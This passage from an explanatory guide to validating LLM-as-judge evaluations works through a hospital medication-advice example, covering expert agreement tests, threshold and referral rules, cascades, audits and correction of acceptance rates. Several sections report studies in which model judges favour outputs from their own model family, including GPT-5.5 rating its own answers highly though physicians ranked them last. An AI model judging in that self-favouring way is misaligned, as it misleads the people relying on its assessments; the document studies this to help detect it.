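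In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) fitted three language models to people's ratings of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then tested them on questions not used in the fitting. On these questions, the average correlation with the ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. The raters were not identified as medical experts, and because the data combine their ratings, nobody can tell how much of the low correlation comes from disagreement among them.

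Repeated questions also make the intervals too narrow. If the 20 bad test answers come from only eight questions, they contain less information than 20 unrelated answers would. The team can allow for this with a *bootstrap*, in which they draw whole questions at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculate the specificity. They repeat this a thousand times or more and use the range that holds the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

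### GDPval's grader and the second expert

Splitting the training and test data carefully keeps the score from being inflated, but it doesn't show what score is good enough. Since experts disagree with each other, many researchers compare the quality model with a second expert.

For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks for 44 occupations. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts in the relevant occupation compare unlabelled work by language models and by a professional. The blinding was imperfect because experts can recognise a model by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

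The team also trained a grading model, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons in the style of the professionals. That places it closer to a quality model than to a prompted judge, although training a model to grade in the experts' style need not mean fitting it to their verdicts. To measure agreement, the team gave each verdict a value of 1 for preferring the language model's work, 0 for preferring the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. With *H* for the expert's verdict and *A* for the grader's,

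agreement = average of 1 − |*H* − *A*|.

The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time by this measure, compared with 70.8% for two experts.

The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%. Measured from 50%, the grader's score is about three-quarters of a second expert's. Always favouring the professional, GDPval's equivalent of accepting every answer unread, would do better than always calling a tie, since the experts rated even the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, below the professional in 52.4% of cases.

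Agreement also varied by model. It was highest for weak models, whose work the experts could easily tell from a professional's, and lower for OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that language models favour their own output. The grader is therefore less reliable on the models a developer most wants to compare. The agreement figures also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not handle reliably, for instance because they required internet access or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI released the grader as a cheaper proxy but does not consider it a full substitute for expert comparison, which it still recommends.

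### A statistical test for replacing an annotator

GDPval sets two percentages side by side without a rule for how close they have to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose such a rule. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 answers, and the judge labels them too.
2. The team sets one person aside. For each answer, it works out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the absent person.
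3. It finds the fraction of answers on which the judge matched the others at least as well as the absent person did (*ρ*ⱼ), and the fraction on which the absent person matched them at least as well as the judge did (*ρ*ₚ). Ties count towards both.
4. It tests whether *ρ*ⱼ is significantly greater than *ρ*ₚ − *ε*. The margin *ε* is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
5. It repeats this with each person set aside in turn and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

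Calderon and colleagues set *ε* at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost the most. The test is therefore most lenient for expert labels, which are the most valuable. A hospital pays for pharmacists because mistakes about medicines are dangerous, so it has good reason to choose a smaller *ε*.

When one label dominates, the basic test can also pass a judge that ignores the answers. Suppose three pharmacists label 100 answers, each rejects 10, and any two of them share 6 rejections. The "judge" is a rule that accepts everything. The test compares the rule with the first pharmacist, using the other two as the reference. The rule and the pharmacist tie on the 90 answers the pharmacist accepted. Of the other 10, suppose both colleagues reject 5, disagree with each other on 2, and accept 3. The pharmacist then does better on 5 answers and the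 rule on 3. Ties count for both, so *ρ*ₚ is 0.97 and *ρ*ⱼ is 0.95. The difference of 0.02 is well below the margin of 0.2, so the rule passes. It would pass even if both colleagues had rejected all 10, because the difference would be only 0.1.

Something similar seems to have happened with real data. On the SummEval news summaries, a small Mistral model's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet Mistral matched or beat a randomly chosen expert on 62% of items, while GPT-4o did so on 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute the anomaly partly to unbalanced labels. They offer a modified test for such data, and the hospital would need to use it.

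The researchers ran the standard version of the test on six prompted judges. Three of the text collections had expert labels: SummEval, comparisons of chatbot conversations, and ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers. None of the judges passed on the first two, and two versions of GPT-4o passed on the third. When the researchers added four labelled examples to the prompt, a small step towards fitting the judge to the labels, two of the judges usually passed on SummEval.

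The test assumes that the same people label every item, which is hard to arrange in a hospital where pharmacists work shifts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published an extension in November 2026 that drops this requirement. Each item still needs at least three human labels, but anyone can have supplied them. The procedure draws items at random with replacement, picks three human labels for each, and computes Krippendorff's alpha. It then swaps one of the three labels for the judge's and computes alpha again. With *R*ₕ for agreement among the people and *R*ₘ for agreement in the mixed group, the judge passes if

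*R*ₘ + 0.1 × (1 − *R*ₕ) > *R*ₕ

in at least 95% of several hundred such draws. In other words, the swap may increase disagreement by at most a tenth.

This version correctly rejects the accept-everything rule because alpha corrects for chance. Alpha among the three pharmacists is about 0.56, and the swap can lower it by at most about 0.04 and still pass. Replacing one pharmacist's labels with "accept" every time lowers alpha to about 0.25.

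Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models as judges on 20 datasets. The prompted judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. All of them passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on the persuasion or loneliness data. Much of the data is everyday material like this, so the pass rate is a poor guide to how judges would do against pharmacists. They also checked the test itself, using photographs whose correct labels are known. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

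About 100 items were often enough, though accept-or-reject labels need more. For the hospital, 100 random answers would include only about 10 bad ones. The hospital would also have to pay for a third reading of each test answer, since only two pharmacists read each one. The test is uninformative when people barely agree, because even random labels can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They also point out that the test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the people.

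### Whether matching the experts is enough

A model judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In another part of their study, Artiles and colleagues used a prompted GPT-5.5 to compare research reports that an automated system had written. They recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI, and had five of them judge each of 10 pairs of reports. The model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It sided with the expert majority on 8 of the 10 pairs.

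A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose one report in each pair is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so agreement of 58% gives *p* = 0.70. A judge that picks the better report with probability *q* agrees with an expert with probability 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), so agreement of 68% gives *q* = 0.95. Under these assumptions, even a perfect judge would agree with an individual expert only 70% of the time.

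With only 10 pairs, the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, and at 54%, *q* would be 0.60, worse than a typical expert. A more serious problem is the assumption that experts err independently. If most of them favour the more polished report regardless of its findings, a judge with the same preference will agree with them just as often, and the "better" report in the calculation will only be the one that most people prefer.

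Matching a second expert is also a weak test when experts agree little. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had two experts rank the same six long answers for *EuroExec*, a benchmark of business decisions. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.34, which means, ignoring ties, that the experts put about two-thirds of the pairs in the same order. A judge could match that level of agreement and still disagree with an expert on about one pair in three.

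Some teams use several judges and treat agreement among them as a sign of quality. In a paper from June 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues argue that such judges can agree on the wrong thing. They analysed answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people, who were again not identified as experts, and by five prompted judges. The average correlations between pairs were as follows:

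| What they scored | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

For the first two criteria, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the human level. For task quality, which covers constraints a reader can check, it was 88%.

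Mukherjee and colleagues describe this geometrically, treating each rater's scores, minus their average, as a vector. The correlation between two raters is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Judges that share a bias have vectors that point in a similar direction, away from those of the human raters. Averaging several judges' scores cancels their individual noise, which narrows the angle to the human scores, but the shared bias remains.

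To compare judges and people fairly, the researchers measured both against the average of two people. For task quality, averaging two judges brought the angle to 55.5°, smaller than a third person's 56.4°. For acceptable language, all five judges together reached 67.6°, and the trend suggests that an unlimited number would level off at about 66.5°, still larger than the human 64.4°. For hallucinations, the projected shortfall is less than one degree, too small to support a firm conclusion. The contrast between checkable and subjective criteria is also less certain than the table suggests, because only one criterion was checkable.

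The hospital can make the same comparison by reporting agreement among the judges, among the pharmacists, and across the two groups together. High agreement among the judges is encouraging only if agreement across the two groups is also high.

### Prompted judges against clinicians

Two medical studies from 2026 compared prompted judges with clinicians on questions that health workers had asked. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that US physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool. For each question, physicians from the matching specialty compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models without knowing which system had written them. The 149 physicians judged accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. The three general-purpose models then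 judged the same comparisons.

The judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the rest of the ranking. Four systems form six pairs, so there are 30 pairs to order across the five criteria. The reported correlations imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro ordered 22 of the 30 as the physicians did, Claude Opus 4.8 ordered 19 and GPT-5.5 ordered 12. Combining the three judges gave 14, about what guessing would achieve. The judges also reported wider margins between systems than the physicians did.

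Some of these disagreements may mean little, because the physicians rated Gemini and Claude almost equally on accuracy. The comparison is also between whole systems, so it doesn't show how often a judge would be right about a single answer. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and its own tool ranked first. Only 1.2% of the physicians it emailed completed the survey. The researchers were independent of the company and analysed the data without knowing which system was which.

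Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) studied answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda (*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, *npj Digital Medicine*). Six general practitioners from a district hospital scored answers by five language models and by clinicians from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, and discussed any scores more than a point apart. Five prompted LLM judges received the same criteria and four examples of human scores.

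The researchers counted a judge as equivalent on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent on 4 of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. A simple average of all five judges was equivalent on only one criterion. A weighted average was equivalent on five, but the researchers had chosen the weights to fit the clinicians' average scores, so five is probably an overestimate.

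Equivalence in this sense is a weak requirement, because two graders can give the same average score and still disagree about which answers are good. On individual answers, a judge and a clinician had an average weighted kappa of 0.22, compared with 0.32 for two clinicians and 0.53 for two judges. The higher agreement among judges fits what Mukherjee and colleagues found.

No judge matched the clinicians on demographic bias. The judges gave almost every response a perfect score, while the clinicians found problems in some. A judge that always gives a perfect score behaves like the accept-everything rule, and its overall agreement with the clinicians could still be high if biased answers are rare. A hospital that cares about a rare fault needs enough examples of it in the test set to measure specificity for that fault separately.

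The two studies also tested whether judges favour their own family of models. In the American study, GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly, particularly on accuracy and usefulness, although the physicians had put them last on every criterion. In the Rwandan study, the odds of a higher score from Gemini were 1.66 times as great for answers from its own family, and the odds from GPT-5 were 1.23 times as great for answers from its own. MedGemma, a medical model, slightly favoured answers from outside its family. Clinicians had the strongest preference, with odds 2.65 times as great for answers written by other clinicians. These figures alone do not prove bias, because one group's answers may be better, and Rwandan clinicians may know things about local practice that the models missed.

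A fairer measure of self-preference subtracts other raters' scores for the same answers. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for health advice and found that judges did not prefer answers from their own model family, so self-preference seems to vary between models and tasks. The hospital can still take an easy precaution by choosing a judge from a different family than its assistant and checking the judge's errors on each system separately. If the judge makes more mistakes on one system than another, correcting both totals with a single error rate will not make them comparable.

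Other medical tests have been more favourable. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, where a prompted GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested. Each of those criteria covered whether a response contained something specific, whereas the Rwandan study used scores from 1 to 5 for broad qualities. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a prompted judge scored summaries of patient records with a nine-part checklist and agreed closely with human evaluators (0.82, where 1 is perfect). A judge can check a summary against the record it came from, but needs knowledge from outside the text to assess advice to a health worker. The warfarin example falls between the two, since a drug guide can settle whether there is an interaction but not how urgently the nurse should call the prescriber.

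### What a team can check without labels

Discarding clearly bad judges first avoids paying for expert labels to test them. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) describe checks for this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, and tried them on a coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared each judge with two commercial ones, tested whether judges favoured models from their own family, and checked whether the choice of coach depended on the choice of judge. The checks showed that some of the coach's responses had been cut off, and that one judge reported hallucinations that no other judge's scores supported. They planned to compare the judges with experts last, but no dental hygiene expert has yet graded the responses, and they state that the earlier stages cannot validate a judge's accuracy.

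Repeating the same grading is another easy check, and it shows how closely a judge's scores could match the experts' at best. If the scores from two runs correlate at 0.49, the scores from one run cannot correlate with the experts' at more than √0.49 = 0.70, because the rest of the variation is noise. Consistency between runs does not guarantee agreement with experts, however. In the Rwandan study, repeated runs of the same judge had an average weighted kappa of 0.90, four times the figure between a judge and a clinician.

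A rule that rejected every answer shorter than 40 words would be perfectly repeatable and would belong to no family of models whose answers it might favour. It would also pass a check for constant scores. The hospital would have to compare the rule's verdicts with the pharmacists' to find out that the rule was useless.

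## Accepting, rejecting or referring individual responses

Suppose the hospital now uses each score to accept or reject an individual answer. The assistant writes 10,000 new answers, of which 1,000 are bad. If the quality model has the same sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.70) as on the test set, the hospital accepts 8,400 answers, of which 300 are bad, and rejects 1,600, of which 700 are bad. So 3.6% of the accepted answers are bad, and 56% of the rejected ones are fine.

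The second figure is high because good answers outnumber bad ones nine to one, so wrongly rejecting a tenth of the good answers produces 900 mistakes. This is a good reason not to throw rejected answers away. If pharmacists read all 1,600 rejected answers, nearly half will be bad, compared with one in ten when they read answers at random. But the 300 bad answers that the model accepted still reach the nurses.

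### Setting the threshold from the costs

A higher threshold lets fewer bad answers through and rejects more good ones. Suppose the team tries a looser and a stricter threshold on the same 10,000 answers:

| Threshold | Accepted | Bad among the accepted | Rejected | Good among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9,280 | 550 (5.9%) | 720 | 270 (38%) |
| Current | 8,400 | 300 (3.6%) | 1,600 | 900 (56%) |
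| Strict | 6,400 | 100 (1.6%) | 3,600 | 2,700 (75%) |

Moving from the current threshold to the strict one stops 200 more bad answers but withholds 1,800 more good ones, or nine for each bad answer stopped. This is worth doing if letting a bad answer through does more than nine times as much harm as withholding a good one. The loose threshold is the best of the three only if letting a bad answer through does less than about 2.5 times as much harm.

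If the scores are calibrated, the team can calculate the threshold directly. Write *p* for the probability that an answer is acceptable, *B* for the cost of accepting a bad answer and *G* for the cost of withholding a good one. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B* and rejecting has an expected cost of *pG*, so the model should accept when

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *G*).

With *B* = 100 and *G* = 5, the threshold is 0.95. Few hospitals could put a number on the harm of a wrong dose, but a hospital can start from a threshold and calculate the ratio of harms it implies. A threshold of 0.8 implies that giving a bad answer is only four times as harmful as withholding a good one, and a pharmacist can judge whether that is absurd.

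### Referring the middle

With referral, the model accepts answers above one threshold, rejects those below another and sends the rest to an expert. If a pharmacist's reading costs *E* and the pharmacist is always right, referral is cheaper than accepting when *p* is below 1 − *E*/*B*, and cheaper than rejecting when *p* is above *E*/*G*. With *E* = 2, the hospital should accept above 0.98, reject below 0.40 and refer everything in between. If a reading cost more than about 4.8, referral would never be worthwhile.

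Suppose these two thresholds match the strict and loose rows of the table. The model then accepts 6,400 answers, of which 100 are bad, and rejects 720, of which 270 are good. The pharmacists read the other 2,880 and find 450 bad ones. The total cost is 17,110, compared with 23,500 for the strict threshold alone and 34,500 for the current one. In practice, the width of the middle band may depend on how many answers the pharmacists have time to read.

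### How *Trust or Escalate* guarantees agreement

The figures above assume that the team knows how many bad answers each threshold lets through, but it has to estimate this from a few hundred labelled answers. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that allows for the uncertainty in such an estimate. A language-model judge compares two responses and gives a verdict only when it is confident enough. The method works in three stages.

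1. **Estimating confidence.** The judge sees five examples of one person's preferences and predicts which of two new responses that person would prefer. It repeats this for five people. The judge's verdict is the response with the higher average probability, and that average is its confidence.
2. **Choosing the threshold.** The team takes about 500 pairs that people have labelled and starts with a very high threshold. It counts the pairs the judge would keep, *n*, and the verdicts among them that disagree with the human label, *k*. It then finds the highest true disagreement rate that could plausibly have produced so few disagreements, and lowers the threshold step by step until this rate exceeds the target.
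3. **Escalating.** A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, a stronger model takes over, and then a stronger one still. If the last is also unsure, nobody gives a verdict. Each model has its own threshold, which the team sets using only the labelled pairs that the earlier models passed on.

In the first stage, simulating people reduced GPT-4's calibration error on one set of chat responses from 0.217 to 0.095. However, using examples with random labels instead reduced it to 0.113, so most of the gain seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging, and little from imitating particular people's preferences.

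The "highest plausible rate" in the second stage is the largest *R* for which

*P*(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ *δ*,

where *δ* is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, here 10%. The hospital can apply the same formula to bad answers among those it accepts. Suppose it wants at most 5% of them to be bad. On 200 labelled answers, the current threshold might accept 168, of which 6 are bad. That is only 3.6%, but *R* is 6.2%, so the threshold fails. A stricter one that accepts 128 answers, 2 of them bad, has an *R* of 4.1% and passes. The search has to start at a threshold that keeps enough answers, because even a perfect record on fewer than 45 cannot establish a 5% limit. Going in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure also matters, since a team that tried every threshold and picked a favourite could end up with one that passed by luck.

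Jung and colleagues set a target of 80% agreement with people on comparisons from the public voting site Chatbot Arena. Their cascade met the target while judging 79.1% of the pairs, and the two cheaper judges, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, decided 88.1% of those. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a target of 85%, the cascade judged 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Picking the threshold from GPT-4's observed disagreement, without the safety margin, met the target in only 54% of the splits.

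The labels in these tests came from users and hired annotators, so the results do not show how much the cascade could cover if it had to agree with pharmacists. The target is also far too low for medicines, because the hospital could already meet it by accepting every answer unread. The limit should therefore apply to bad answers among those accepted.

The guarantee requires the labelled cases and the new ones to come from the same source, although in one test the method still met its targets when the two sets came from different chatbots. It covers the accepted cases as a group, so most of the errors could concern a single drug. It is also a guarantee of agreement with the labels, including any mistakes in them.

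The researchers had several people label the same Chatbot Arena pairs, and they agreed less on the pairs the cascade had declined (0.82 on average, against 0.90 for the rest). If the same holds for pharmacists, two pharmacists would often disagree on the answers the hospital refers, so a single pharmacist's reading may not settle them.

### Later methods

Several later methods keep the basic idea. In 2025, Xu and colleagues sent a reward model's uncertain comparisons to a strong language-model judge. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, show the judge each pair in both orders and average the probabilities, so that a judge that always favours the first response ends up near 50% and declines. They also use a simpler test for the threshold. With a limit of *α* on the share of wrong verdicts among those accepted, *n* accepted cases and *k* errors, the threshold passes if

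*k* − *αn* ≤ −1.

For the hospital's current threshold, 6 − 0.05 × 168 = −2.4, so the threshold passes the 5% limit that it failed above. Both calculations are correct, but they provide different guarantees. *Trust or Escalate* keeps the error rate within the limit for 90% of the calibration sets a team might draw, whereas SCOPE keeps the average error rate across all such sets within the limit. A hospital that will draw only one set has reason to prefer the stricter guarantee of *Trust or Escalate*.

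With the error rate limited to 10%, SCOPE's observed rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%. Its largest judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave verdicts on 54% of the MT-Bench pairs at that limit and on 7% when the limit was 5%. Setting a threshold by hand gave error rates of 18% to 25% on the same data.

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of judges that vote, with a separate threshold for each judge because confidence scores are much higher for some models than for others. The method limits wrong verdicts as a share of all cases, including those the panel declines to judge, so the guarantee is much weaker when the panel declines often. If the hospital accepted only 1,000 of its 10,000 answers and 300 of those were bad, the error rate would be 3% by this measure, but 30% of the accepted answers would be bad.

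All these methods depend on verdicts being right more often when the judge is more confident. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this relationship weakens when a judge picks the best of many responses. They compared agreement at pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the higher threshold had lower agreement. For one judge of summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with twenty. They propose having the judge draw up a shortlist and then choose from it, which reduced the figure to 4% or less at each stage.

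Recent cascades have cut the cost of judging responses. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested one that starts with JEV, a commercial model that returns only a verdict and its probability. JEV costs less than half a percent of what GPT-6 does per judgement. It compared 1,610 pairs of responses, and the 31% with the least certain verdicts went to GPT-6. The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new collections of harder questions, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost. The thresholds for these collections were set with 100 labels from each. The paper also found that, with about 100 labels, allowing for sampling error when setting thresholds cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

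### Confident errors and random audits

Referral catches only the errors that the model makes with low confidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, JEV made 3,744 judgements with at least 90% confidence and got 5.3% of them wrong, so a threshold of 0.9 would let through about 200 errors. Between 25% and 41% of GPT-6's errors on preferences had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 12–21% of JEV's. Confidence was also a poorer guide when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one, which at the hospital would be a polished answer that gives the wrong dose.

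Asking a second model doesn't help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave JEV and three inexpensive language models the same written criteria for judging responses that people had graded, including physician-graded health advice from HealthBench. None of the judges was fitted to the labels. When JEV was confidently wrong, the other models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors. Cascades that started with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. This is consistent with the JEV and GPT-6 results, where the main gain was also in cost.

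The hospital therefore needs pharmacists to read a random sample of the answers the model accepts. If they read only the referred ones, they will never see the bad answers it accepted, and the system will look better than it is. With the current threshold, a sample of 200 accepted answers would contain about 7 bad ones (200 × 300/8,400). That result would give a 95% interval of 1.7% to 7.0%, so the 8,400 accepted answers might contain from about 140 to 590 bad ones. The estimate is imprecise, but a sample of this size would reveal if 15% of accepted answers were bad.

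The sample has to be random across all accepted answers, including those with the highest scores. The team can oversample answers close to the threshold if it weights the results as it did when collecting labels. The pharmacists should not know which answers the model accepted, so it helps to mix in some rejected answers. The team can also use these to estimate how many good answers the hospital is losing.

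A small audit can easily miss a rare fault. If 0.5% of accepted answers share a fault, a random sample of 200 will include none of those answers 37% of the time. The judges in the Rwandan study, which gave nearly every answer a perfect score for demographic bias, would never have referred a biased one. The hospital would also need a targeted search to find a fault like that.

The scores of the bad answers in the audit can help the team decide what to do next. If most are just above the threshold, raising it will stop them. If they are spread up to 0.99, raising it will mainly give the pharmacists more to read, and the team should investigate which faults the model failed to detect.

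### Errors that no threshold repairs

Suppose 100 nurses ask whether a patient with back pain may take ibuprofen, and the assistant says yes each time. The answer is safe for 95 of the patients and dangerous for 5 who have kidney disease. If the quality model doesn't receive the patient's record, it gets the same input in all 100 cases and gives the same score. No threshold can then separate the five dangerous answers from the rest, even if the score is a perfectly calibrated 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 would accept all 100 answers, and one of 0.98 would refer them all.

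Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much prompted judges miss when they can't see the material a response was supposed to respect. They gave the judges the same outputs with and without that material. In one case, an assistant had retrieved three passages about adding a second floor to a house and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three runs, but it caught the error when it was also given the passages.

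Three judges also checked 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Youden's J was between 0.13 and 0.17 without the document and between 0.55 and 0.59 with it, so even the weakest judge with the document did far better than the strongest without it. A hospital in this position would gain more from connecting the model to its patient records than from buying a better model.

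Extra material helps a judge only if it suits the task. When the researchers gave a judge the source for a different question, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Even a correct reference answer can mislead a judge. For news summaries, providing the article reduced the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged as errors from 80% to 31%, but adding a good human summary raised it to 70%. The judge probably treated anything missing from the human summary as unsupported. A reference did help on questions with one correct answer. A pharmacist's model answer should therefore help a judge check a maximum dose, but it could mislead the judge on open advice, where several different answers are acceptable.

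Given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source text, the judge found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% when given the full source, but it raised slightly more false alarms. Making the judge cite a numbered sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. These figures are less certain than those for the 1,100 claims, because a language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error.

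If the hospital returns a rejected answer to the assistant for revision with the judge's complaint, instead of referring it, the revision can be worse than the original when the judge hasn't seen the full instructions. Kumar and colleagues tested such revisions on instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The original responses met 84% of the requirements. Revisions met 70% when the complaints came from a judge that saw neither the request nor the requirements, 87% when the model was told to revise without a complaint, and 88% when the judge saw the full instructions. Most deployed judges at least see the request, but in a smaller test, complaints from a judge that saw the request without the requirements still lowered the result by 8 points.

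When evidence is missing, it is better to look for it before calling an expert. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it flags the answer for human review. Searching made the judge less certain in 14–29% of cases, so the second attempt needs its own threshold. With a limit of 20% on wrong verdicts, searching raised the share of answers one judge could decide on one set of questions from 7% to 82%. With a limit of 5%, none of the four judges could decide more than 21% of the answers in any set. All four were small models, and the correctness labels came from automatic comparison with reference answers.

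The hospital could search its own drug guide and the patient's record in the same way. If the record is missing, the system should refer the answer to a pharmacist whatever its score, and the pharmacist will need the record too.

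## Estimating how good a system is and ranking systems

The hospital can also add up the model's verdicts to estimate what share of its assistant's answers are acceptable, or whether another assistant would do better. The model's mistakes cancel out in this total only if it rejects as many good answers as it accepts bad ones. In the last example, 9,000 of the 10,000 answers were acceptable, but the model accepted 8,400 because it rejected 900 good answers and accepted 300 bad ones.

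### Correcting the raw acceptance rate

Write *θ* for the true share of acceptable answers, *Se* for the model's sensitivity and *Sp* for its specificity. The model accepts a share *Se* of the good answers and a share 1 − *Sp* of the bad ones, so its raw acceptance rate is

*p* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *θ*) = *Jθ* + (1 − *Sp*),

where *J* is Youden's J. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, this comes to 0.6*θ* + 0.3. The hospital's own assistant, A, is truly 90% acceptable and gets a raw rate of 84%. An assistant B that is truly 60% acceptable gets 66%. The real gap of 30 points looks like 18, because the model's errors shrink every gap by a factor of *J*. They also flatter any assistant that is truly below 75% and understate any that is above it.

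Scoring more answers doesn't help. With 10,000 answers, the usual 95% interval around A's raw rate runs from 83.3% to 84.7%, well below 90%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with the same two error rates and found that such intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of *θ* where the two errors balance.

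Solving the equation for *θ* removes the bias:

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / *J*.

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For assistant A it gives (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60 = 90%, and for B it gives (0.66 − 0.30)/0.60 = 60%.

The hospital has to estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of expert-labelled answers that the model has also scored. If *n* is the number of scored answers, and the calibration set contains *m*₁ good answers and *m*₀ bad ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately the square root of

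[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / *J*².

Suppose the hospital uses its 200 test answers, 180 good and 20 bad, as the calibration set. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then 3.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the calibration set. The pharmacists' labels alone give an estimate of 90% with a standard error of 2.1 points, so the hospital would do better to ignore the model. The correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to measure error rates, ignores the share of answers the pharmacists accepted, and then divides by *J*, which magnifies the noise.

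Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction gives a better estimate than counting the experts' labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to be better at even one value of *θ*, and at least about 93% when 90% of the system's responses are acceptable. They tested seven prompted judges on comparisons from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, treating the users' votes as the truth, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether the correction gives a better estimate depends on the task as well as the judge. The correction still removed the bias on Chatbot Arena. With a tenth of the votes as the calibration set, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

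The calibration set doesn't need the same share of good answers as the system being measured for the correction to work, so a team can choose the mix. For assistant A, it would be a mistake to label mostly bad answers because they are scarce. The formula above gives the best split of 200 labels as about 29 bad and 171 good, and an even split would raise the standard error to 4.6 points. When most answers are good, a small error in sensitivity affects far more answers than a larger error in specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to choose the split.

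### When systems have different error rates

More usefully, the hospital could measure the model's error rates once and reuse them for every assistant it considers, without collecting new labels. This works only if the model makes mistakes at the same rates on each assistant's responses.

Suppose the hospital is considering two more assistants, C and D. D's answers are acceptable 85% of the time, and the model makes its usual errors on them, so the raw rate of 81% corrects to 85%. C's answers are acceptable 80% of the time, but its bad answers are more fluent and the model catches only half of them. C's raw rate is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 82%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.82 − 0.30)/0.60 = 86.7%, which wrongly ranks C above D.

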